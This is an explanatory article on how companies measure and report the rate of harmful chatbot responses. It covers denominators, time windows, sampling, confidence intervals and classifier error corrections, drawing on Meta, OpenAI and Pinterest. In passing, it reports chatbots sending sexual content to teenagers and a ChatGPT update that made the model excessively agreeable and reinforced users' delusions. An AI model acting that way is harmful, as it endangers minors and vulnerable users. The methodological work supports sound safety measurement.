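People who use the product only now and then can also dilute per-user rates. ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users in early 2025 to 800 million that October. If the number of people in distress had stayed the same, their share of users would have halved.

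Including homework help doesn't make the overall rate wrong. It is real use, and someone who wants to know what the chatbot mostly does should count it. But a company can mislead readers by citing a fall in the rate as evidence that the product has become safer, because the rate can also fall when harmless use grows. Publishing the number of harmful responses along with the rate would let readers check whether that number had fallen or total use had grown.

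### Which products and which teenagers

Meta's 0.02% covered Meta AI and AI Studio together, so one product could have diluted the other. Here is an invented split that gives the same total rate:

| Product | Responses to teenagers | Sexual responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 90 million | 2,000 | 0.002% |
| User-made characters | 10 million | 18,000 | 0.18% |
| Both together | 100 million | 20,000 | 0.02% |

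In this example, the characters send sexual content about 80 times as often as the assistant, but readers can't tell this from the combined figure. The real difference is unknown, and readers would need separate rates for the two products to see it. It may be small, or the assistant may even be worse, since The Wall Street Journal's reporters got both products to have sexual conversations.

The denominator also depends on which users Meta classified as under 18. For *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, 404 Media tested minors' access using accounts whose signup birthdates made them under 18. If Meta also relied on signup birthdates for its percentage, a 14-year-old who had claimed to be 20 would have counted as an adult, and the figure would exclude all responses to that teenager, harmful or not.

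This matters mainly because some teenagers who lie about their age probably do so to get at things meant for adults, and so use chatbots differently from everyone else. Suppose that, besides the million registered teenagers, another 100,000 have adult accounts, and that each receives 100 responses, of which 0.2% are sexual. That adds 20,000 sexual responses to the 20,000 already counted, which makes 40,000 out of 110 million responses. The rate for all teenagers is then 0.036%, nearly double the published 0.02%.

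Companies can also estimate age from how people behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically moves people to the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. That could catch some teenagers who lie, but it also makes mistakes. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses media for children, found that ChatGPT did not properly move the nonprofit's test accounts to the teen version even though the testers had stated a minor's age. OpenAI disputes that this testing reflects how the safeguards work in practice. If the fault is real and common, though, a harm rate for the teen version would leave out some of the teenagers it is meant to describe.

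### The choice of window

A longer time window normally raises the share of users who have received at least one harmful response, because each person has more chances to receive one. The harm rate per response stays about the same over a week, a month or a year if the chatbot's behavior doesn't change, because harmful responses and total responses grow in proportion. OpenAI's weekly user shares would probably have been higher over 30 days, so they aren't directly comparable with another company's monthly figure.

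Readers also can't add up the weekly shares to get a yearly share. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Multiplying that by 52 gives 7.8%, which would be the yearly share only if entirely different people showed the signs each week. If the same 1.2 million people showed them every week and the user base didn't change, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. On these assumptions, the number of people over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 62 million, which is too wide a range to be useful.

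OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty about the yearly figure by counting distinct accounts over the year. Phang and colleagues did something similar when they followed heavy voice users for up to three months. Most showed little change or a decline in emotional cues, while a small group showed a steady increase. That suggests some people would be counted week after week. But a habit of affectionate conversation may last much longer than a suicidal crisis, so the study can't supply the yearly figure.

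The dates of the window can matter even more than its length. Suppose a chatbot sends sexual content to teenagers in 0.04% of responses before the company fixes a fault and 0.01% afterwards. If traffic is steady, a 30-day window gives a rate of 0.04% if it ends on the day of the fix, 0.01% if it begins the next day, and 0.02% if it covers ten days before the fix and 20 days after. The company could truthfully publish any of these rates, and readers couldn't tell which window it had chosen without the dates.

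The Wall Street Journal published its investigation of Meta on a Saturday in April 2025, and Gülen reported the 0.02% the following Monday. On the Tuesday, 404 Media found that accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio. The 30-day window must have ended before 404 Media's test, and most or all of it probably came before the block. That counts in Meta's favour, since it suggests that the company didn't get its low figure by first shutting teenagers out of AI Studio. But Meta had already made other changes while the newspaper was investigating, including sharply limiting explicit audio conversations in celebrity voices, and the window may have started after those.

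The block itself would change any later rate. In the invented split above, removing the user-made characters would cut the teenagers' rate from 0.02% to 0.002%, although the assistant had not improved. Teenagers who stayed on their registered accounts would benefit, receiving 18,000 fewer sexual responses a month. Any who opened adult accounts to get back to the characters would keep receiving the same responses, but the teenagers' rate would no longer include them.

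A long measurement period can also hide a short failure. In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, which Platformer links to users falling into harmful delusions. Suppose a similar update raised a chatbot's harm rate from 0.02% to 0.2% for three days before the company withdrew it. The rate for the 30 days around it would be 0.038%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. The rate for a week that included all three days would be almost 0.1%, about five times the usual level.

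## How conversations are sampled and how precise the estimate is

When a company estimates a harm rate from a sample, the result depends partly on which responses are drawn. In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection, and the estimate would be right on average over many samples. An estimate from a single sample can still be far from the true rate, and often is when harm is as rare as 1 response in 5,000. The company could instead use software to label every response, but a model good enough to judge difficult cases costs money each time it runs, and people still have to check its work.

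Say a company labels 10,000 randomly chosen responses and finds two harmful ones. Its estimate is 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.002% to 0.07%. The true rate could easily be 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 1,400. The usual textbook formula for the interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the estimated rate and n is the number of responses in the sample. With only two harmful responses, the formula breaks down and gives a lower limit below zero. The intervals in this table come from an exact method that works for small counts.

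| Responses labelled | Harmful responses found | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.002% to 0.07% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% | 0.010% to 0.037% |
| 480,000 | 96 | 0.02% | 0.016% to 0.024% |

Precision depends mainly on how many harmful responses the sample contains. A margin of error of one fifth of the rate requires about 96 of them, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² is about 96. At a rate of 0.02%, finding that many takes a sample of about 480,000 responses. The total number of responses the chatbot sends hardly matters, so 480,000 is enough whether it sent 20 million that month or 20 billion.

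A company that wants to show improvement has to estimate two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ (what statisticians call 80% power), it needs about this many responses in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% takes about 235,000 responses from before the change and another 235,000 from after it. With only 10,000 from each period, the company would expect to find two harmful responses before the change and one after. Even though the rate had halved, there would be about a 40% chance that the second sample contained at least as many harmful responses as the first.

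A sample with no harmful responses doesn't show that the rate is zero. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 ÷ n when there are no cases in n responses. For 10,000 responses, that limit is about 0.03%. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.02% would produce no harmful responses in a sample of that size about one time in seven.

Meta warns that the upper limits it gives for its rarest violations can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. For a chatbot rate of 0.02%, such a movement would be as large as the rate itself.

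OpenAI's Signals project, which publishes statistics on how people use ChatGPT, gives an idea of the sample sizes companies work with. Its first version used 100,000 messages a month, which is enough to estimate the share of a common topic precisely. If 5% of messages are about technical help, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points. But if 0.02% of responses are harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 20 harmful ones, giving an interval of roughly 0.012% to 0.031%. OpenAI cautions that its figures for smaller groups, such as the topics people discuss in one US state, are less precise. At the same harm rate, a group of 1,000 responses would most likely contain no harmful ones.

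OpenAI gave neither a sample size nor a margin of error for its October 2025 estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. It warned that small differences in how it measures conversations involving distress can change the numbers significantly because those conversations are so rare. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since a published 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range.

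Even a well-calculated interval usually accounts only for random variation between samples. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), who study misinformation on social media, note that prevalence estimates have several sources of uncertainty and that researchers rarely quantify them together. A larger sample narrows the interval, but it doesn't correct a bad definition or a sample that excludes people it should include.

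### When harmful responses come in runs

The calculations above assume that the company samples each response separately. It may prefer to sample whole conversations, because a reviewer needs the context anyway and can label every response while reading. But responses from one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the company learns less from ten responses in one conversation than from ten in different conversations.

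The 480,000 responses in the table could come from 48,000 conversations of ten responses each. If every harmful conversation contains five harmful responses, the 96 harmful responses come from only about 19 conversations. The interval then has to be based on about 19 cases instead of 96, which widens it from 0.016–0.024% to about 0.012–0.031%, because each additional harmful conversation in the sample would raise the count by five.

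Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses drawn per conversation, and ρ measures how alike responses in the same conversation are, from 0 if they are no more alike than responses from different conversations to 1 if they are identical. In the example, ρ is about 0.44 and the design effect is 5, so the 480,000 responses give about the same precision as 96,000 independently drawn ones. Drawing all the responses of selected users can widen the interval even more, because a user may return to the same sexual role-play every evening.

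A company can reduce the problem by taking only one response from each conversation. Chatterji and colleagues did this with users' messages, choosing about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations at random and then one message from each. To estimate a share of all responses this way, the company needs to weight each response by the number of responses in its conversation. Within a chosen conversation, each response has a 1 in 5 chance of selection if there are five and a 1 in 100 chance if there are a hundred. Without weighting, responses from long role-plays will count too little toward the estimate.

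Separate draws give a good estimate of last month's rate. But if a few hundred people received most of the harmful responses, next month's rate could change considerably because some of them left, even if the chatbot is no safer.

### Sampling more where harm is likely

Labelling 480,000 responses to find 96 harmful ones is wasteful if the company has some idea where the harmful ones are. Meta samples some parts of Facebook more heavily for this reason. Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, adjusts the chance of selection for each individual post. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's system, which the company had run daily for more than a year.

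Pinterest wants to know what share of a day's views went to posts that broke a particular policy. Its safety software gives posts a risk score, and posts without one get a typical score, such as the day's median. Each post then receives a sampling weight:

weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the post had that day and s is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a post with twice as many views is twice as likely to enter the sample, and a post with twice the risk score is nearly twice as likely. The small positive number ε gives even a post with a risk score near zero some chance of selection. Dividing a post's weight by the total of all weights gives p, the chance of picking that post on any one draw.

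A language model then labels the selected posts, without using the risk score as evidence. At this stage the sample contains far too many violations, because Pinterest went looking for them. To undo this, it divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection, using a formula that statisticians call the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator:

estimated rate = sum of (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (C ÷ p)

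Y is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over all the draws. If two posts have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be sampled, that post counts a tenth as much. In a reasonably large sample, this weighting removes the bias that the risk scores introduced.

On a hypothetical day with a million views, posts with a risk score of 0.99 received 10,000 and posts with a score of 0.01 received 990,000. If we ignore the tiny ε, the risky posts have a total weight of 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900, and the others have the same total, 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900. Half of the draws will therefore come from the risky posts, although they received only 1% of the views. The company makes 10,000 draws and finds 100 violations, all among the risky posts.

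| Risk score | Draws | Violations | Each draw counts as | Weighted draws | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 100 | 1.01 | 5,051 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | | 505,051 | 101 |

Each draw is weighted by 1 divided by the post's risk score. The weight leaves out views because posts with more views were already more likely to be drawn. The raw sample has a violation rate of 1%, but the weighted rate is 101 ÷ 505,051, or 0.02%. Dobi and colleagues' formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.016% to 0.024%. A simple random sample would need 480,000 labels to be as precise as this sample of 10,000.

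The estimate is this precise only if the risk score misses very few violations. If just one of the 5,000 low-risk draws had been a violation, it would have counted as 100 violations and doubled the estimate to 0.04%. By the rule of three, 5,000 draws without a violation rule out only rates above 0.06% among the low-risk posts, which is three times the whole estimate. The interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because its formula measures variation among the draws, and there was no variation among the low-risk draws, since none of them was a violation. A company that publishes such an interval should also say how many low-risk items it checked.

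Pinterest monitors the cost of uneven weights with a number called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² ÷ sum of a², where a = C ÷ p for each draw

In the example this comes to about 5,100, so for estimating something equally common in both groups, the 10,000 draws would give about the same precision as 5,100 equally weighted ones. For rare violations, the number can overstate or understate the precision. Here a reader could conclude from it that the company had effectively lost half its sample, when the company found 100 violations instead of the two it could expect from a simple random sample. Pinterest's staff therefore also track how many violations each sample contains.

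Dobi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial set of 300,000 posts. Raising γ from 0, which ignores the risk score, to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising it to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but made the interval almost three times as wide as at 1 because a few posts with low scores and very large weights dominated the estimates. When the researchers made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%. A company using this design would therefore lose precision if its safety software didn't keep up with new kinds of content.

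On Pinterest, using the risk score made the share of violations in the samples 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company could typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in a rate. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, but detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day would take roughly 900 violations in each day's sample, so violations in that policy area must have made up far more than 0.02% of views. If violations were as rare as those Meta reports, a company could detect only much larger changes with the same number of labels.

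### Using the design for a chatbot

Pinterest measures views of posts, so one label can classify a million views. A chatbot response normally has one reader, so each label would classify only one response. C would be 1 for every response, and the weights would depend only on the risk scores.

A company could still label far fewer responses. If sampling by risk score raised the share of harmful responses in the sample elevenfold, as in Pinterest's best cases, about 44,000 labels would yield as many harmful responses as 480,000 random ones. The estimate would be somewhat less precise because the responses would be weighted unevenly. Larger samples are also affordable now. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model cut Pinterest's costs by more than 90% and that the system can process over a million items a day, though the model makes mistakes. A company the size of Meta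 or OpenAI would struggle to argue that a sample large enough for a useful margin of error is too expensive.

The risk scores could come from the software that companies such as Anthropic already use to screen conversations. Software that judges one response at a time would probably give low scores to a conversation that turns romantic gradually, and harmful responses with low scores make the weighted estimate unstable. The company could instead draw and score whole conversations. C would then be the number of responses in the conversation, and the number of harmful ones would replace C × Y. The same formula would give the share of responses that are harmful, and because each conversation counts as one draw, the interval would account for harmful responses that cluster within a conversation.

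Estimating the share of users who received something harmful requires a different sample. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then some of each user's views, but they leave the details to future work. For a chatbot, a few responses per user wouldn't be enough. If five of a teenager's 100 responses were harmful, a reviewer who read six at random would miss all five about 73% of the time. The company would have to read every response the selected users received or model the ones it hadn't read.

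Reading private chats also raises privacy problems that don't arise with public posts. Chatterji and colleagues removed personal information and classified the messages automatically so that no one had to read them. To estimate a harm rate this way, someone would still need to check the classifier against human judgment on at least some conversations.

### Conversations outside the sample

Weighting can correct for some conversations being less likely to be sampled, but not for conversations that had no chance of being sampled. If a company excludes certain conversations, it can only estimate the rate among the rest. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't cover the excluded conversations.

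Companies' help pages mostly explain which conversations they use for training. The companies may examine other conversations for safety, so a harm rate may include conversations that are off limits for training. OpenAI did not state which conversations its October 2025 estimates covered. For its study of how people use ChatGPT, however, Chatterji and colleagues reported excluding users who gave an age under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts.

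These choices were reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they would leave serious gaps in a harm rate. The sample would exclude someone banned for repeatedly producing sexual content, along with all the responses that led to the ban. It also could not be used to calculate a rate for teenagers.

**Deleted chats.** When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, with some exceptions for security and legal reasons (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). If a company with this policy draws its sample at the end of a 30-day window, chats deleted in the first days may already be gone. Sampling every day, as Pinterest does, would catch more of them.

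The loss matters because people don't delete chats at random. Suppose a chatbot gives teenagers 100 million responses, 20,000 of them sexual. If the teenagers delete a tenth of all these responses but half of the sexual ones, 90 million responses remain, 10,000 of them sexual. The company would report a rate of about 0.011%, although the true rate was 0.02%.

**Temporary chats.** ChatGPT also has a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the company doesn't use these chats to improve its models unless the user saves them, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI could include them in a harm rate if it sampled them within that period, but it is not known whether it does. Some people presumably choose this mode because the subject is sensitive, so leaving these chats out could make the rate too low.

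**Opted-out users.** People who use ChatGPT as individuals can opt out of having their new conversations used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a sample leaves these people out, it isn't clear whether the measured harm rate would rise or fall. Some may be hiding disturbing conversations, while others may just want to protect ordinary private information, such as their tax returns. The company could find out by using automated tools to compare the two groups' rates, if its privacy promises allow that.

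**Voice.** A company may have less to examine when people speak to a chatbot. OpenAI trains on dictated audio from individual users only if they choose to share it, and normally deletes the clip within 30 days after the user deletes the chat. Mistral AI, a French company, may train on voice messages sent to its chatbot Le Chat by people on individual plans unless they opt out, but excludes Team and Enterprise customers by default. DuckDuckGo, a search company that offers voice chat through OpenAI's models, promises that neither it nor OpenAI keeps recordings after the session ends. A transcript may remain, but it won't show whether the chatbot sounded flat or seductive. The Wall Street Journal's reporters found Meta's chatbots having sexual conversations in celebrity voices, and Meta hasn't said whether the responses it used to calculate its 0.02% figure included speech.

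**Business accounts.** OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business products by default. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* also leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, its programming tool, and states that its statistics probably underrepresent business and technical use. Most office work is harmless, so leaving it out would usually raise a harm rate. But business products also include the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. Conversations on a companion app built this way could be some of the riskiest, and OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT would not include them.

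**Blocked responses.** A response that a filter stops before anyone reads it shouldn't count as exposure to harm. Facebook's rate for posts also excludes content blocked before anyone sees it, but it includes views from before Meta removed a post or covered a disturbing one with a warning. The chatbot equivalent is a response that appears on the screen for several seconds before the software withdraws it. If the chatbot's developer stores only the refusal that replaced it, a reviewer would find a harmless response where the user had read a harmful one.

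### User reports and ratings

Users report some harmful responses, and these reports can come from conversations outside the company's sample. If a user gives a ChatGPT response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. A harm rate calculated from these conversations would be misleading because users choose which ones the company sees.

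In a probability sample, the company knows each response's chance of selection and can correct for it. It can't correct user reports this way because nobody knows how likely a given user is to report a given response. If users report 1% of 20,000 harmful responses, the company receives 200 reports. If it then makes the report button easier to find and users report 3%, it receives 600, even though the chatbot produces just as many harmful responses.

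Dobi and colleagues note that users don't report content they were looking for. This is a particular problem for chatbots because the only person who sees a sexual role-play is often the one who asked for it. On Pinterest, the estimated rates correlated only weakly with the number of reports the company had confirmed.

Ratings are even harder to interpret, because people rate whether they liked a response. A user with a delusion may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with it, and a teenager may give a thumbs-down to one that refuses to continue a sexual scene. A company that used thumbs-down ratings to measure harm would count the refusal as harmful and miss the response that agreed with the delusion.

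Reports are still valuable for finding problems. If the true rate is 1 in a million, a random sample of 480,000 responses would contain no harmful ones more than half the time, but a parent who sees one could report it to the company the same day.

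## How labelling errors distort a small rate

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives the wrong rate if the company mislabels the responses in it. Suppose a classifier labels a million responses, 200 of which are harmful, so the true rate is 0.02%. It flags 160 of the harmful responses and 100 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 100 | 999,700 | 999,800 |
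| Total | 260 | 999,740 | 1,000,000 |

Three percentages describe how well it did:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful responses that the classifier finds. Here it is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, 160 ÷ 260, or about 62%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, 100 ÷ 999,800, or about 0.01%.

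The company would report a rate of 0.026%, which is 30% too high. Its classifier labels 99.986% of the responses correctly, but overall accuracy means little when harm is rare, because a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.98% of them correctly.

The measured rate adds together the harmful responses that the classifier finds and the harmless ones that it flags:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

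Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Meta did not publish labelling error rates with its 0.02% figure. The figure could contain both kinds of mistake, whether people or software labelled the responses. The table shows what a measured 0.02% would mean at different error rates.

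| Recall | False positive rate | True rate | Harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.04% | 400 |
| 80% | 0.01% | about 0.0125% | 125 |
| 20% | 0.01% | about 0.05% | 500 |
| 80% | 0.02% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, harmless responses mislabelled as harmful account for the whole 0.02%, so the data are compatible with a chatbot that never sent teenagers anything sexual. The third and fourth rows have the same false positive rate, but the published figure is too high in one and much too low in the other. Without the error rates, readers can't tell whether a published figure is too high or too low.

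The two kinds of error can also cancel out, leaving the measured rate nearly right even when the classifier is often wrong about individual responses. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the errors cancel at a true rate of about 0.05%, where the classifier misses 100 harmful responses per million and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue, and the model's 8 false positives and 16 misses shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

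### False positives when harm is rare

Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce as many false flags as correct ones. Dobi and colleagues calculated that if 0.1% of views on Pinterest broke a policy and the labelling model had a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flags would be false. In a million views, a model with 90% recall would find 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flag 999 harmless views, so the measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly double the true one. If the true rate were 0.02%, the same model would report about 0.12%, about six times the true rate.

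Misses have a more limited effect on the measured rate. A recall of 90% lowers it by a tenth, however rare the harm is. Pinterest therefore designs its labelling prompts to keep false positives as low as possible with an acceptable recall. But a classifier that flags very little can miss a lot of harm. If it had no false positives and only 10% recall, a measured 0.02% would mean a true rate of 0.2%. Recall therefore matters at least as much as false positives to someone relying on the figure for reassurance.

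Pinterest's experts also found that most of the model's false positives were posts that came close to breaking the policy. If the same is true of chatbots, parents may still object to some of the responses that inflate a company's figure.

OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between precision and recall in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. A system that catches more of the conversations it is looking for also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that rate, a test that is right for 99% of both sick and healthy people will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick person it finds.

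The comparison also applies to OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania, which was the same, one in 10,000 messages. A false positive rate of 0.005% would account for half of that estimate. OpenAI did not publish its error rates or say whether it had corrected for them. The headlines about hundreds of thousands of users in crisis may therefore have exaggerated the problem, or understated it if the system missed many real cases.

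False positives inflate a reported rate more when a company counts affected users instead of responses. With a false positive rate of 0.01% per response and 100 responses per user, a company could report that 1% of its users had received harmful content from a chatbot that never produced any.

Labelling errors can also make a real improvement look smaller. The chatbot in the third row of the table above has 125 harmful responses per million and a measured rate of 0.02%, and half of its flags are false. If the company halves the number of harmful responses, the measured rate falls by only 25%, to 0.015%.

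Changing the classifier can make a chatbot appear to have improved when it hasn't. Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single human reviewer. In one policy area, the models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the reviewer's to 4 points above it. If a company switched from a model with 80% recall to one with 62%, and neither produced false positives, its measured rate for the same responses would fall by more than a fifth.

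### Testing the classifier

A company can estimate these error rates by comparing the classifier's labels with careful human reviewers' labels, but the estimates depend on which responses it uses. Developers often build test sets with similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Suppose a classifier catches 475 of 500 harmful responses in such a test set and wrongly flags 5 of 500 harmless ones. On this test set, its recall is 95% and its precision is 99%.

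In real traffic with 200 harmful responses per million, the same classifier would find 190 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be below 2%, and the company would report a harm rate of about 1%, fifty times the true rate. Even if the classifier flagged none of the 500 harmless examples, the rule of three implies that its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 false flags per million responses.

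Small test sets cause the same problem in published research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model had a false positive rate of about 3.2%, estimated from only 94 dissimilar pairs. The Rogan–Gladen correction would make any measured rate below 3.2% negative, and the researchers set negative results to zero, so a measured rate of 0.02% would also become zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates for a film catalogue came from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

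Pinterest's rule of thumb is to start correcting once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.02%, that threshold is 0.002%, or one false flag in 50,000 harmless responses. To show that its classifier was below this threshold, a company would need to run it on about 150,000 responses that people had checked were harmless and get no false flags.

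The examples used to test a classifier can also be too easy. Almost any classifier would score well on explicit role-plays and cake recipes, but real traffic includes harder cases, such as romances that build up over fifty messages and frank but appropriate answers about puberty. Dobi and colleagues warn that a test set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates if the classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than others. Pinterest instead has people check a random part of its daily sample, and weights the results the same way as the sample.

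There is a cheaper way to deal with false positives. The company can have people read every response that the classifier flags and discard the false ones, because:

true rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall

In the example at the start of this section, people would read 260 responses and keep 160 as harmful. That gives the classifier's precision with almost no extra work, but it doesn't show how many harmful responses the classifier missed.

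Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed responses are among the unflagged ones. In the example there are 40 of them in 999,740, or about one in 25,000. If people read 10,000 unflagged responses at random, they would find none of the 40 about two times in three. If they found none, there could still be up to about 300 missed responses per million, so the classifier's recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 100%, and the true rate from 0.016% to 0.046%. Sampling by risk score may not help much, because the responses that the classifier missed may also have low scores.

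Apart from disagreeing about what counts as harmful, human reviewers also miss things. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in 80 conversations with an automated food and drink ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9. They disagreed about 8, and in 7 of those, one of them had missed a real defect. A company that relies on one reviewer per response will probably overestimate its classifier's recall, because the reviewer will also miss some of the harmful responses that the classifier missed.

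Reviewers should also label the responses before they see the classifier's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which could have biased people towards agreeing with it.

### Blind spots that models share

A company's classifier and chatbot may make the same mistakes if they are built from the same model or trained on similar data and guidelines. If a chatbot has learned to treat a slowly developing romance with a 14-year-old as acceptable, it will take part in one, and a classifier that has learned the same thing will label the chatbot's responses harmless.

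A classifier's recall can be lower in real traffic than in tests. A well-trained chatbot refuses most of the requests it can recognise as harmful, so the harmful responses it does send will include many that it could not recognise as harmful. A classifier similar to the chatbot is likely to miss those too, though it may do very well on a test set of harmful text from other sources.

Using several models to label responses helps less if they tend to miss the same items. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, argue that language models' errors may be related because the models share training data and methods. They analysed the labels that three now-old models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, gave to 1,000 items, 650 of which experts had judged toxic. The models missed about 20%, 34% and 65% of the toxic items. If their misses had been unrelated, all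 three would have missed about 4.5% of the toxic items, but they all missed 14.2%, so a company that accepted every unanimous "harmless" label would have overlooked about one toxic item in seven.

Models can also share false positives. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on news comments and found that all seven too often flagged comments containing "you" as toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

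Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often. Haiku's labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a slight fall. The usual correction for error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points, because it applied the same error rates to every comment. Yue and Vance found that they could rule out the false trend with a thousand human labels if they chose which comments to label at random with known probabilities.

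Haiku did not have this problem with "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so the bias may not affect chatbot harm rates. But a classifier could wrongly flag responses for some other harmless feature, such as pet names, that is more common in a companion character's responses than in a general assistant's. The company would then overstate the difference between the two products, and applying the same correction to both would not fix the error.

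### Correcting the rate

When a company knows its classifier's error rates in the relevant traffic, correcting for them can greatly change the estimated rate of harmful responses. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label 2,977 British police incident logs. The model labelled 12.8% of them as showing evidence of substance misuse. After the researchers adjusted for errors found by human reviewers, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

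Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a newer method called prediction-powered inference. This method doesn't estimate recall or the false positive rate. It measures how far the model's rate is from the human rate in a smaller sample that both have labelled, and subtracts the difference:

estimated rate = model's rate in the large sample − (model's rate − human rate in the smaller sample)

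Suppose a model flags 0.026% of a large sample. In the smaller sample, it flags 0.027% and people find 0.021%, a difference of 0.006 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 0.026% gives an estimate of 0.020%. Both methods assume that the company chose the smaller sample at random from the same data. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations.

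Neither method removes the need for human labels when harm is rare. For the classifier at the start of this section, their variance formula implies that people would have to label about 336,000 random responses to get a margin of error equal to one fifth of the rate, compared with 480,000 without a classifier. The classifier reduces the labelling by only about 30% because a random sample contains so few of the responses it misclassifies.

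*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is meant to make better use of a small number of human labels. It estimates the true rate together with the labelling model's recall and false positive rate, but allows only values of those two rates that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error, a measure that penalises large mistakes, by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the labelling model's confidence. The estimate can be biased if the allowed ranges leave out the true values.

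When the true rate of harmful responses is 0.02%, an error in the assumed false positive rate shifts the estimate about 5,000 times as much as an error of the same size in the assumed recall. But companies can easily make much larger errors in estimating recall. Being wrong about recall by 30 percentage points has roughly the same effect as being wrong about the false positive rate by 0.006 percentage points.

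### When the rate can only be bounded

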